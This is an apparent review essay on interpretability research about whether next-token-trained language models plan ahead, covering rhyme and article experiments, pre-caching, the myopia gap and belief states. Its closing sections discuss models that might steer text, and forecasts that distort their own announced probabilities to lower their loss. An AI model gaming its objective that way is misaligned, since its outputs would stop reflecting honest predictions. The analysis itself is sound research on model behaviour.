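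To find that connection, Hanna and Ameisen used *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that translate part of a layer's activity into a long list of *features*. Most features are zero on any given text, and each ideally stands for a single concept. At the word "is" in the sentence about financial records, the 14-billion-parameter model had active features for "accountant", which activated other features that promote the word "an".

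Hanna and Ameisen then changed the features for the coming noun and measured the effect on the article:

- Where a model had chosen correctly, they set the features to zero. The probability of the correct article fell, but only in the "an" cases.
- Where a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features by five. The probability of the correct article rose sharply in the "an" cases and hardly moved in the "a" cases.
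- Multiplying randomly chosen features instead did not improve performance.

The difference between "an" and "a" is expected from the loss calculation, because guessing the noun does little to improve a prediction of "a".

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the feature for "accountant" promotes "an" directly because it happens to resemble the output code for "an". They boosted the noun features while holding all other features fixed. This made the effect much weaker, so a large part of the influence must pass through intermediate features that select the article.

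The method worked less well in Spanish and Chinese. In Spanish, where "el" or "la" depends on the gender of the noun, the models had few features for the coming noun, and changing them made little difference. Chinese has measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread" and depend on the noun that follows. In ten Chinese sentences, swapping the noun features of one sentence for those of another produced the matching measure word in about 20 to 52 per cent of cases, with larger models generally doing better. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan task by task, for tasks that are common enough and affect the loss enough.

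### Rhyming couplets

A rhyme can depend on a choice made a whole line earlier, whereas an article comes just before its noun. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on rhyme. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model answered with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

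Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", with changes to the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When they inserted features for "green", which doesn't rhyme, the model could be made to produce "green" instead of a rhyme.

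This evidence is vivid but limited. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that it consists of a few persuasive examples from one proprietary model, so outsiders cannot repeat the work.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model from Google. The model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for a feature that pointed to a later word and whose suppression would change the next token, change something in between and remove the later word, but found none. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the final step, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues call this *improvisation*, meaning that the model chose the rhyme when it reached the point where the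 rhyme was needed.

Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in Qwen-3. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme for about 60 per cent of 985 first lines. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with those from another couplet, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. With the replacement still in place, a model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the altered ones.

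A few cases were more promising. In some couplets, the largest model had a feature for a specific word such as "night" shortly before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in unrelated stories. Sometimes the model adapted the preceding words to fit, writing "had a recurring dream" when they boosted "dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10 per cent of the outputs contained the boosted word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words.

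#### A wider test with a different result

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models, and described implicit planning as a universal mechanism. Their method, which needs no transcoders, averages a model's hidden states over 85 lines that end in one rhyme, such as "-ing", and over 85 that end in another, such as "-ight". It then adds the difference between the two averages, slightly enlarged, to the hidden state at the end of a new first line.

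After this change, nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one. The middle of the line often changed as well. One model had continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Afterward, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the middle of a line prepares for its rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model supply a last word again. Only the rest of the second line could now suggest the rhyme. All the models chose a word from the right rhyming group more often than chance. For lines written under the altered rhyme, they chose words that fit the new rhyme at a similar rate.

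This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they measured whether the altered line made that rhyme easier to reach. A strong push might produce the rhyme after almost any line, which would hide a modest contribution from the line's words. Maar and colleagues removed the push and the first line, so their test is more sensitive to that contribution.

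Nainani and colleagues, who found that planning is "not universal", probably also disagree with Maar and colleagues because they looked for a representation of one specific later word, whereas Maar and colleagues changed a whole family of rhymes. A model could prepare for some word ending in "-ight" without having chosen between "night" and "light".

#### At the line break or at the rhyme word

Ma and Rui asked where in the text a model keeps the information about the coming rhyme. They took pairs of similar first lines, such as one that ends in "fright" and one that ends in "fear", and copied hidden states from the second into the first. If a position matters, the continuation should now rhyme with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the percentage of continuations that switched to the new rhyme when they copied the states of every layer at one position:

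| Model | States copied at the last word | States copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Each figure comes from 100 continuations but only five pairs of lines. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the last word to the line break about halfway through the layers, and Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. The other models depend on that last word throughout. Probes could also read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but changing the states there had almost no effect.

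The other models may still anticipate the rhyme. A model could attend to "fright" from every position in the second line and produce early words that suit the rhyme, without storing a plan at the line break. The lines that Maar and colleagues tested suggest that models do some of this. But selecting candidate words before the line begins, as Lindsey and colleagues reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku, appears to be uncommon in open models.

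### Base models

Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further to be an assistant, and that training may explain the couplet about the rabbit. Open models are more useful here because their developers often release the base model along with the version trained to follow instructions.

Maar and colleagues tested the base and further-trained versions of every model except Qwen3-32B, which had no public base version. They found evidence of planning in both versions, though it was generally stronger after the further training. They also altered the hidden state at the question mark to move models' answers from one noun towards another, such as from "heart" towards "eye". The article before the noun ("a" or "an") shifted to match in all 23 models. Altering the hidden state at the line break had a pronounced effect on rhyme in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and the effect also appeared in their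 base versions.

Hanna and Ameisen compared the base Qwen-3 models with the further-trained versions by behaviour alone. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models were slightly better at choosing "an" in the sentences about professions. Only the models with further training learned to write "is" reliably in the sentences about dogs, which involve arithmetic. Hanna and Ameisen attributed the difference to the training data, since the sentences about professions resemble ordinary text, while arithmetic is a focus of the later training.

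Nainani and colleagues made the comparison on short programming problems, using the first 60 that the instruction-trained Gemma-2-2B solved. In one problem, the program has to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. After the name of the list, the program needs a comma if it specifies what to sort by, and a closing bracket otherwise. The comma therefore depends on the later "1", which picks out the second item, much as "an" depends on "accountant". A feature for the "1" was already active while the model was predicting the comma. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

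In other problems the same model improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next. Some cases could not be classified because the later token already appeared in the prompt. The base model also planned, but it did worse on problems that involve planning than on those that need only improvisation, which it solved. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training refines planning that the base model already has. Anticipation therefore does not need reinforcement learning, though later training can strengthen it.

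### When training fails to teach looking ahead

A task devised by Bachmann and Nagarajan shows how the third premise can fail. The task uses a map with a central point from which five paths lead outwards, each with several stops. The model receives a list of all the connections, the starting point and a goal at the end of one path, and must write out the stops from the start to the goal.

Only the first stop is hard to predict. Five stops are next to the start, and to choose the right one, the model must work out which path leads to the goal. An easy way is to trace the path back from the goal. Each later stop is easy to predict because the stop before it has only one onward connection.

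Under teacher forcing, the model always has the correct previous stop, so it can get all the later stops right by looking up one connection at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The cheat never uses the goal, so once the model has learned it, the later stops no longer help it learn to trace the path backwards, and it can still only guess the first stop. They argue that more data would not help, because the cheat gets the later stops right no matter how many examples there are.

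Looking ahead would still lower the loss. With five paths, guessing the first stop gives a loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and tracing the path would reduce it to zero, a larger saving than in the "accountant" example. But the loss on the first stop alone does not guide the network to a procedure of several steps.

The contrast with articles is probably due to what the model learns from predicting later tokens. To predict "accountant" after "an", it has to learn what people who handle financial records are called, and it can use the same knowledge one token earlier to choose the article. In the path task, it learns from the later tokens only to look up the next connection, which doesn't help it predict the first stop.

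Bachmann and Nagarajan offered the task as a counterexample to the idea that next-token training can teach anything, and conjectured that more complex planning tasks have the same problem. They also tried a training method in which the model does not see the earlier stops. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up paper, reports that this method did not work consistently but gave further evidence that teacher forcing caused the failure.

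Later studies of open models show that the problem doesn't extend to all planning, though most of them involve short distances or a familiar form like the couplet. Hanna and Ameisen think teacher forcing may be one reason planning remains limited, since a model that fails to predict "an" receives it anyway. They suggest that reinforcement learning, where mistakes carry forward, may put more pressure on models to plan.

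### Which kinds of myopia survive

The experiments on articles show that some models trained on per-token losses represent a later word and use it to choose the present one. A myopic objective can therefore produce a system that anticipates. How often models do this depends on the model and the task, and the smallest Qwen-3 models show hardly any sign of it on articles.

These results don't count against value myopia. The chess predictor looked ahead only to get one move right, and the features for "accountant" can likewise help predict "an". None of the experiments showed a model making a worse prediction now in order to make a better one later.

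The couplets are compatible with consequence-blindness. A poet might write "like a starving" because it allows the rhyme "rabbit", and a model can predict that choice without steering, which would mean choosing the words itself for the rhyme they make possible. The chess predictor estimates White's move in the same way. Suppressing "rabbit" would change the line whether or not the model was steering, because the prediction depends on which rhyme the poet seems to have in mind. Steering is a more serious possibility for an assistant like Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose further training may have rewarded whole answers, but the experiment does not establish it.

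A model's representation of a later word does not always help it predict the next word. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", although it could predict the next word, "is", just as well without knowing the capital.

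## Present computation that serves later predictions

If a model represents "Austin" at the word "Texas" because the answer will be useful at a later position, it is pre-caching. But a representation that is useful later often helps with the present prediction too. In "The kettle is on the stove", a model that represents a kitchen scene at "kettle" can give more probability to "whistled" or "boiled" as the next word. The same representation later helps it predict "stove", even if training produced it only because it improved the prediction at "kettle".

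Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call features *breadcrumbs* if a model computes them for the present prediction and they also happen to help later ones. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, they set out to measure how much language models gain from pre-caching beyond the benefit of breadcrumbs.

### How a later loss changes earlier computation

Attention lets the loss at one position depend on computation at earlier positions, so minimizing a sum of per-token losses does not train each position in isolation.

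To make the consequence exact, Wu and colleagues imagine that a transformer has a separate copy of its parameters at each position, θ₁ to θₙ. Let ℓⱼ be the expected loss at position *j*. It depends on θ₁ to θⱼ, since position *j* can read from earlier positions but not from later ones. The total loss is

$$\ell(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_j)$$

In a real transformer all the copies are the same θ, so a change to θ alters the computation at every position at once. By the chain rule, the gradient is the sum of the gradients for the separate copies:

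$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

Here *i* is the position where the computation happens and *j* is the position whose prediction it affects. With three predictions, the sum has six terms:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at position 1 | ∇θ₁ ℓ₁ | ∇θ₁ ℓ₂ | ∇θ₁ ℓ₃ |
| Computation at position 2 | 0 | ∇θ₂ ℓ₂ | ∇θ₂ ℓ₃ |
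| Computation at position 3 | 0 | 0 | ∇θ₃ ℓ₃ |

The gradient terms on the diagonal adjust the computation at each position to improve that position's own prediction. The terms to the right of the diagonal, where *i* is smaller than *j*, adjust the computation at position *i* to improve the prediction at position *j*. The gradient of a myopic objective therefore reinforces computation at one position that improves predictions at later positions.

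A text with 64 predictions has 64 terms on the diagonal and 2,016 to the right of it, but these counts don't show how large the terms are. Wu and colleagues measured both groups in checkpoints of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. Throughout training, the diagonal terms added up to a larger gradient than the others did.

Under teacher forcing, a later loss can reach an earlier position only through the hidden states, so its gradient rewards that position for what it stores but not for what it predicts. Each layer reads what the layer below computed at earlier positions, so a chain of sequential computation can't have more steps than the model has layers, however long the text is.

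### When positions compete

Suppose the first position can store only one number, *h*, which the second position reads. The loss is (*h* − 1)² at the first position and (*h* − 3)² at the second. Training *h* on the first loss alone gives *h* = 1, with losses of 0 and 4. Training it on the sum gives *h* = 2, with losses of 1 and 1, so the first prediction gets worse but the second improves by more.

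If the first position can instead store two numbers, one for each loss, then storing 1 and 3 makes both losses zero. Positions compete only when capacity is limited, as Oesterheld also concluded from his toy model.

The second number still serves only the later prediction, and the first loss is the same whether that number is 3 or 300. A model with spare capacity could therefore do a lot of pre-caching without making its present predictions worse.

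### The myopia gap and the myopia bonus

Wu and colleagues call a model myopic if the parameters at each position minimise the loss at that position, given whatever the earlier positions compute:

$$\tilde\theta_i \in \arg\min_{\theta_i}\; \ell_i(\tilde\theta_1, \dots, \tilde\theta_{i-1}, \theta_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

The myopia gap is the lowest total loss among models that meet this condition, minus the lowest total loss among all models. In the example with one number, the gap is 4 − 2 = 2.

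This definition needs a change for real transformers, which use the same parameters at every position. If θ simply minimised each loss, it would also be choosing what the earlier positions compute, and so would be optimising for pre-caching. Wu and colleagues therefore hold the past fixed. A set of shared parameters θ̃ is myopic if no other θ would do better, summed over all positions, when only the present position uses θ and all earlier positions keep θ̃:

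$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

The breadcrumbs hypothesis is that the myopia gap is small. The gap depends on the architecture and the data, and does not describe any particular trained model. For a given model with parameters θ\*, Wu and colleagues define the *local myopia bonus*, which is how much the present predictions would improve if each position could ignore the future while the past stayed as it is:

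$$\hat c(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*, \theta) \Big)$$

In the example with one number, the ordinary model has *h* = 2. The loss at its first position could fall from 1 to 0 if the computation there served only that position's prediction and not the second's, so the bonus is 1.

#### Training a myopic transformer

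Wu and colleagues train a myopic model by deleting the off-diagonal terms from the gradient. Later positions still read the hidden states at earlier positions, but a stop-gradient prevents later losses from adjusting those states. The earlier states can still help later predictions, though training never shapes them to do so.

This procedure provably leads to a myopic model under certain conditions, including that the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it curves upward everywhere like a bowl. A neural network's loss doesn't have this shape, so the proof gives a reason to use the method but doesn't guarantee that the resulting model is myopic. Any measured gap is an estimate from particular training runs.

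The estimate can also be too high. In the example with two numbers, the gap as defined is zero, because one of the many models that satisfy the myopic condition stores a 3. Myopic training is very unlikely to find that model, since no training signal favors it. The measured gap would then be due to the missing signal rather than competition for capacity.

### A task that rewards pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task to find out whether a transformer can learn to pre-cache at all. At each of 64 positions, the model receives a random number *xₙ* from a normal distribution and a switch *zₙ*, which is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. It has to output

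$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) \;+\; (1 - z_n)\, x_n$$

The model only has to copy the present number when the switch is 0, but it needs the sines of the previous ten numbers when the switch is 1. The sine of the present number is never part of the present answer, so computing it can only help with later predictions.

A transformer with two layers could solve the task in two ways:

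- **Pre-caching:** At every position, the first layer computes sin(10*xₙ*) and stores it. The second layer reads the ten stored values and adds them up.
- **Brute force:** The first layer does nothing useful. The second layer reads the ten raw numbers, then has to compute all ten sines and add them in one step.

Brute force requires a single layer to compute far more, so a small model should do badly with it. The results below are for models of the same size. Wu and colleagues divided the losses by *p*, because the hard case becomes rarer as *p* falls.

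| Training | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

At *p* = 1, the myopic model did no better than one that always predicts zero. More surprisingly, ordinary training produced a model that stores the sine even at *p* = 0.01, when the stored value has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 10) of never being needed.

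Linear probes confirmed that the ordinary models were pre-caching. After the first layer, the hidden state contained the sine of the current number but none of the earlier sines. Those appeared only after the second layer, as expected with pre-caching. The probes could not have computed the sine themselves, since *x* and sin(10*x*) have almost no linear correlation.

#### Multiplication

Multiplication is a less contrived test. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got the whole answer right 99 per cent of the time and the myopic model 26 per cent.

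*How LLMs are and are not myopic* predicted that a model facing a hard problem later in the text would work on it during the easy predictions before it. Wu and colleagues tested something close to this by padding five-digit numbers with zeros to ten digits. The padding zeros are trivial to predict, so the model can use those forward passes for other work. The extra zeros made the ordinary model more accurate but cut the myopic model's accuracy from 39 to 5 per cent on pairs of five-digit numbers. Wu and colleagues think the myopic model had no incentive to use the extra forward passes and also found it harder to attend to the right digits in the longer input.

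These experiments show that training on isolated losses can produce pre-caching when a task requires it, but they don't show how much ordinary text requires it.

### The gap in language models

For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. They compared four models:

| Model | Loss (nats per token) |
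|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The local myopia bonus is measured with a locally myopic model, a new network that reads its past hidden states from the trained ordinary model. Because later positions also read from the ordinary model, they don't use what the new network computes, so all of its computation can go toward the present token.

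The myopia gap is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12 nats, and the local bonus is 3.28 − 3.26 = 0.02. By comparison, a model that cannot read the past at all does 2.05 nats worse than the ordinary one. The myopic model avoids 94 per cent of that loss, although no position in it ever works for another. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size. (Some of the 94 per cent probably comes from simply reading the earlier words, which requires no computed features.)

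The ordinary model nevertheless seems to give up a little accuracy early in a text for a larger gain later. On a long text from a collection of books, the myopic model predicted the first tokens of each window better than the ordinary model did, but quickly fell behind as the amount of earlier text grew.

#### Larger models

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they describe pre-caching in the larger models as "non-negligible".

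*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes earlier experiments by a team at Conjecture, an AI safety company where its author had worked. The team trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data and tuned the training settings separately for each architecture. Blocking the gradients reduced performance very little at 117 million parameters and more in larger models. The post gives no figures and describes the results as preliminary and not strong evidence. They are useful mainly because a different team found the same trend.

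The Pythia test used passages of only 64 tokens, so computation at any position could serve at most 63 later ones. Since the myopic GPT-2 fell further behind as the past grew longer, a test on longer texts might well find a larger gap.

The other problem is that Wu and colleagues started from the released Pythia checkpoints, which had already undergone ordinary training, and continued with either ordinary or myopic training on 10 million passages. This could bias the gap in either direction. Pre-caching that the models had already learned might survive myopic training, which would make the gap too small. Or switching to myopic training might disrupt a model that relies on pre-caching and leave it too little time to adapt, which would make the gap too large. If larger models have more to unlearn, this disruption could account for part of the trend.

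The growth with size is not a general effect of blocking gradients. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies models in which the gradient cannot pass between groups of layers but can pass between positions. With four groups, the loss added by blocking fell in all three designs as the models grew from 125 to 400 million parameters, in one design from 0.132 to 0.112 nats. The lowest group became a nearly complete predictor by itself and did little to prepare features for the groups above, a pattern the paper calls "representation myopia".

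Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen-3 models anticipate more. This trend is separate from any increase in pre-caching, because a model can look ahead to improve its current prediction without pre-caching anything.

### What a small gap leaves open

The ordinary GPT-2 model could pre-cache a lot even though the gap is only 0.12 nats, because the gap is the difference between two effects, which Wu and colleagues separate in an appendix. The *myopia bonus* is what present predictions gain when positions stop doing computation for later ones, and the *myopia malus* is what the later predictions lose.

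Suppose that in one setting present predictions would gain 0.50 nats and later predictions would lose 0.62, while in another present predictions would gain 0.01 and later predictions would lose 0.13. The gap is 0.12 nats in both settings, but in the first the ordinary model gives up a lot of present accuracy to prepare for later tokens.

Measuring the full bonus would take a separate training run for every position, so Wu and colleagues measured the local bonus, which takes only one. The result, 0.02, suggests that the ordinary model gives up very little present accuracy. This figure may be an underestimate, because the definition requires the best possible parameters and a single training run may not find them.

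Even a bonus of exactly zero would not rule out pre-caching, because a model with spare capacity can prepare for later tokens without making its present prediction worse, as in the example with two numbers. The GPT-2 results are therefore better evidence against a large sacrifice of present accuracy than against pre-caching.

### A feature can be useless where it appears

A feature that does not help the next prediction may arise from what Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call *circuit sharing*, rather than from pre-caching. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* describes how this can happen. If a feature helps the next prediction at some positions, training will produce a circuit that computes it. Because all positions share the same parameters, that circuit may also run at positions where the feature does not help.

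Circuit sharing can occur without off-diagonal terms. Training can reinforce a feature entirely through the diagonal terms at positions where it helps the immediate prediction, so even a myopically trained model can compute things that its present prediction does not need.

Rofin and colleagues split the gradient for a given feature into three parts, which come from the present prediction, from later predictions that use the feature, and from computation that does not pass through the feature at that position. To find out which part produced a feature, they train a model, locate the feature with a probe, and then repeat the training run with the same random choices. At each update of the second run, they measure how far each part of the gradient moves the feature towards its final form.

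#### Two steps of attention

One of their artificial tasks shows what a model loses without pre-caching. The first ten tokens of each sequence are random, and the next ten are drawn from whichever token most often followed "A" in the first ten. In the natural solution, the model uses one step of attention to mark each token that comes after an "A" and a second to collect the marked tokens.

The first step, making the mark, is useless until a second step retrieves it. Under myopic training, no loss rewards the first step for making the second possible. The myopic models predicted the first token of the second half correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with at least 99 per cent for the other models. A simpler task, finding the most common token so far, needs only one step of attention, and the myopic models got at least 96 per cent right.

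#### Othello

Othello is a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Researchers have found that transformers trained only to predict legal moves represent the state of the board. But some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so a model could predict the next move perfectly without tracking those squares.

Rofin and colleagues found that their model represented these squares, though less accurately than the squares that matter. The gradient from the present prediction had no clear effect on them, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both did. The estimated range for circuit sharing (2.9 to 9.9 on their scale) was higher than for pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1). The result comes from one small six-layer model, but it suggests that not every apparently useless feature should be attributed to preparation for the future.

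#### Children's stories

Rofin and colleagues also trained very small language models on simple children's stories. The myopic models had an average loss of 3.29 and the ordinary ones 2.53, a gap of 0.76 nats. This is more than six times the gap in GPT-2, a much larger model, which seems to conflict with the finding that the gap grows with size.

However, the two teams blocked slightly different things. Attention reads an earlier hidden state through learned translations called keys and values. Wu and colleagues count these translations as part of the later position's computation, so the later position's loss can still improve them. Rofin and colleagues place the block after the translations, so a later loss cannot improve how the model translates earlier positions. Their myopic models lost part of their ability to learn how to read the past, as well as the incentive to prepare for the future.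 This probably explains some of the larger gap. The models, data and length of training also differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Grammar did not seem to depend on pre-caching, since probes identified parts of speech about equally well in the ordinary and myopic models. Among the features studied, pre-caching contributed more than the present prediction only to how far into the story a token is, and this was in the middle layers of the ordinary model.

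#### Looking ahead without pre-caching

Retraining a large model takes too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at a time and divided the effect on later predictions by the effect on the next prediction. A feature for the article "An" had a ratio of 0.011, so nearly all of its effect was on the next prediction. Several features for the structure of computer code had ratios in the thousands.

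Rofin and colleagues then trained a simple linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the hidden state, and checked which features the map used. If pre-caching explained why later tokens can be read from hidden states, as *Future Lens* found they can, the map should have relied mostly on features with high ratios. It relied more on features with low ratios. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, at least as an explanation of this kind of look-ahead.

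The evidence covers only short distances and information that a linear map can find. Pre-caching could still be important. For example, a feature that marks an open bracket in a program may matter greatly for predicting a much later token without indicating what the next five tokens will be.

### The Eiffel Tower

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced the ROME editing method, gives a well-known example of computation that seems to happen before it is needed. The researchers changed activity inside GPT models to find which parts determine a factual prediction. Much of the effect came from the middle layers while the model was processing the subject of the sentence. The researchers could also change individual factual predictions by editing parameters in those layers.

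When a language model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it begins to retrieve facts such as the tower's location. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* presents this as confirmation that models compute things for later use, arguing that the next word is almost certainly "is", so the retrieval would be wasted if only the next token mattered.

The experiment shows where the model retrieves the fact, but not why training put the retrieval there. Circuit sharing could produce the same result. Web pages contain phrases like "Eiffel Tower Paris tickets", in which the location is the next word. If training builds a lookup for such cases, the lookup may run whenever the tower is mentioned. Breadcrumbs could also explain the result, since knowing that the subject is a landmark in Paris may help a little with predicting whether "is", "was" or "in" comes next.

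It is also unclear how much the measurements establish. *But is it really in Rome?*, a forum post that re-examined the method, reports that the tracing is less decisive when the next token doesn't involve looking up a fact, or when the model is unsure what comes next. It also found factual knowledge spread over several consecutive layers. The ROME results are what we would expect from pre-caching, but only an experiment that separates the sources of the gradient could show that pre-caching causes them.

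### Hidden states that describe the whole future

A theoretical argument suggests that good predictors should retain much more than the next prediction requires. For example, a source might endlessly repeat a 0, a 1 and a random bit. A predictor that starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle it is.

After "01", the next bit must be the random one. After "10", the 0 could be either the fixed bit or the random one. In both cases, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the bit after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that remembered only its next-bit probabilities would treat the two cases as the same and do worse one step later.

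Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers keep such cases apart. A *belief state* is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the possible states of the source, given the tokens so far. In the example, these are the points in the cycle. If η is the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probabilities of producing token *x* and moving from one state to another, then seeing *x* changes η to

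$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each belief state implies probabilities for the entire future, not only the next token.

In the most relevant experiment, the source produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map from its hidden states to the belief states.

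The distances between the model's representations closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and fitted the differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). If the model had kept only what the next prediction needs, belief states with the same prediction would have had similar representations. The full pattern appeared only when all the layers were combined. The last layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token, because no later position reads from it.

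Shai and colleagues explain that a predictor that minimises its total loss has to preserve any difference between two possible futures, because that difference may eventually affect some next-token prediction. This is a theorem for recurrent networks, which carry a single state from one token to the next. Shai and colleagues say the implication for transformers is much less obvious. A transformer can return to the earlier tokens and work out the difference when it matters. The claim is therefore a hypothesis for transformers, and their results support it.

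The experiment did not block gradients, so it can't show whether the extra information comes from pre-caching. Circuit sharing is a plausible alternative, because knowing the source's state helps predict the very next token in many other cases. A belief state also describes the source at present rather than a plan, though it contains all the information about the future that the past provides.

The sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three different tokens. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full set of belief states to be far too large for a transformer's activations, so the model could represent it only in compressed form. They leave open what information it would keep.

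How much a model's present computation serves later predictions seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information about later outputs was present in a model's computation before it produced its next token. For text from an artificial grammar, the amount of information fell steadily for outputs further ahead. In a path-finding task, where the early steps depend on the destination, it stayed comparatively high.

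Information about later tokens may also go unused. For example, probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in large Qwen and Llama models. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may simply attend strongly to the rhyme word and so pick up information about it that no later computation uses.

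## Making the future easier to predict

A model that steers would change the text itself to make later predictions easier, whereas pre-caching affects what the model stores for those predictions. For example, a steering model might write "Rolls" too often because "Royce" is easy to predict after it. Whether training rewards this depends not just on the loss formula but on whether the model's outputs can change the data it is scored on.

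### Why a fixed text gives no reward for steering

The forum post *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* calls ordinary language-model training "postdictive" because the model predicts something that has already happened. During training, GPT-3 predicted words that somebody had probably written years earlier. A model can't improve its score by influencing an answer that already exists.

As in Oesterheld's toy model, giving "Rolls" more than its true probability would only raise the loss on that word, because it would not make "Royce" appear more often in the training text.

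The usual per-token loss is proper, but it rewards true probabilities only if the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on proper scores makes this assumption, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

### A forecast that changes its own odds

Suppose a newspaper announces a probability *p* that a concert will sell out. Readers hurry to buy tickets if they expect it to, so the true probability *q* depends on the announcement:

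$$q = 0.3 + 0.6\,p$$

The newspaper's score is its squared error, which is (1 − *p*)² if the concert sells out and *p*² if it doesn't. The expected error has two parts:

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term (*p* − *q*)² measures how far the announcement is from the true probability. The term *q*(1 − *q*) measures how uncertain the event is, and an honest forecaster cannot avoid this term.

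| Announced *p* | True *q* | Error from misreporting | Error from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Only 0.75 is self-consistent, meaning that it is still true after the newspaper announces it. But announcing 1 nearly halves the error, because it makes the event much less uncertain and the announcement is wrong by only 0.1, which adds very little to the error.

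The logarithmic loss used for language models has a similar effect. The penalty is infinite if a forecast of 1 turns out wrong, so the best forecast is about 0.95. That forecast makes the true probability about 0.87 and gives an expected loss of 0.43 nats, compared with 0.56 nats for the self-consistent forecast.

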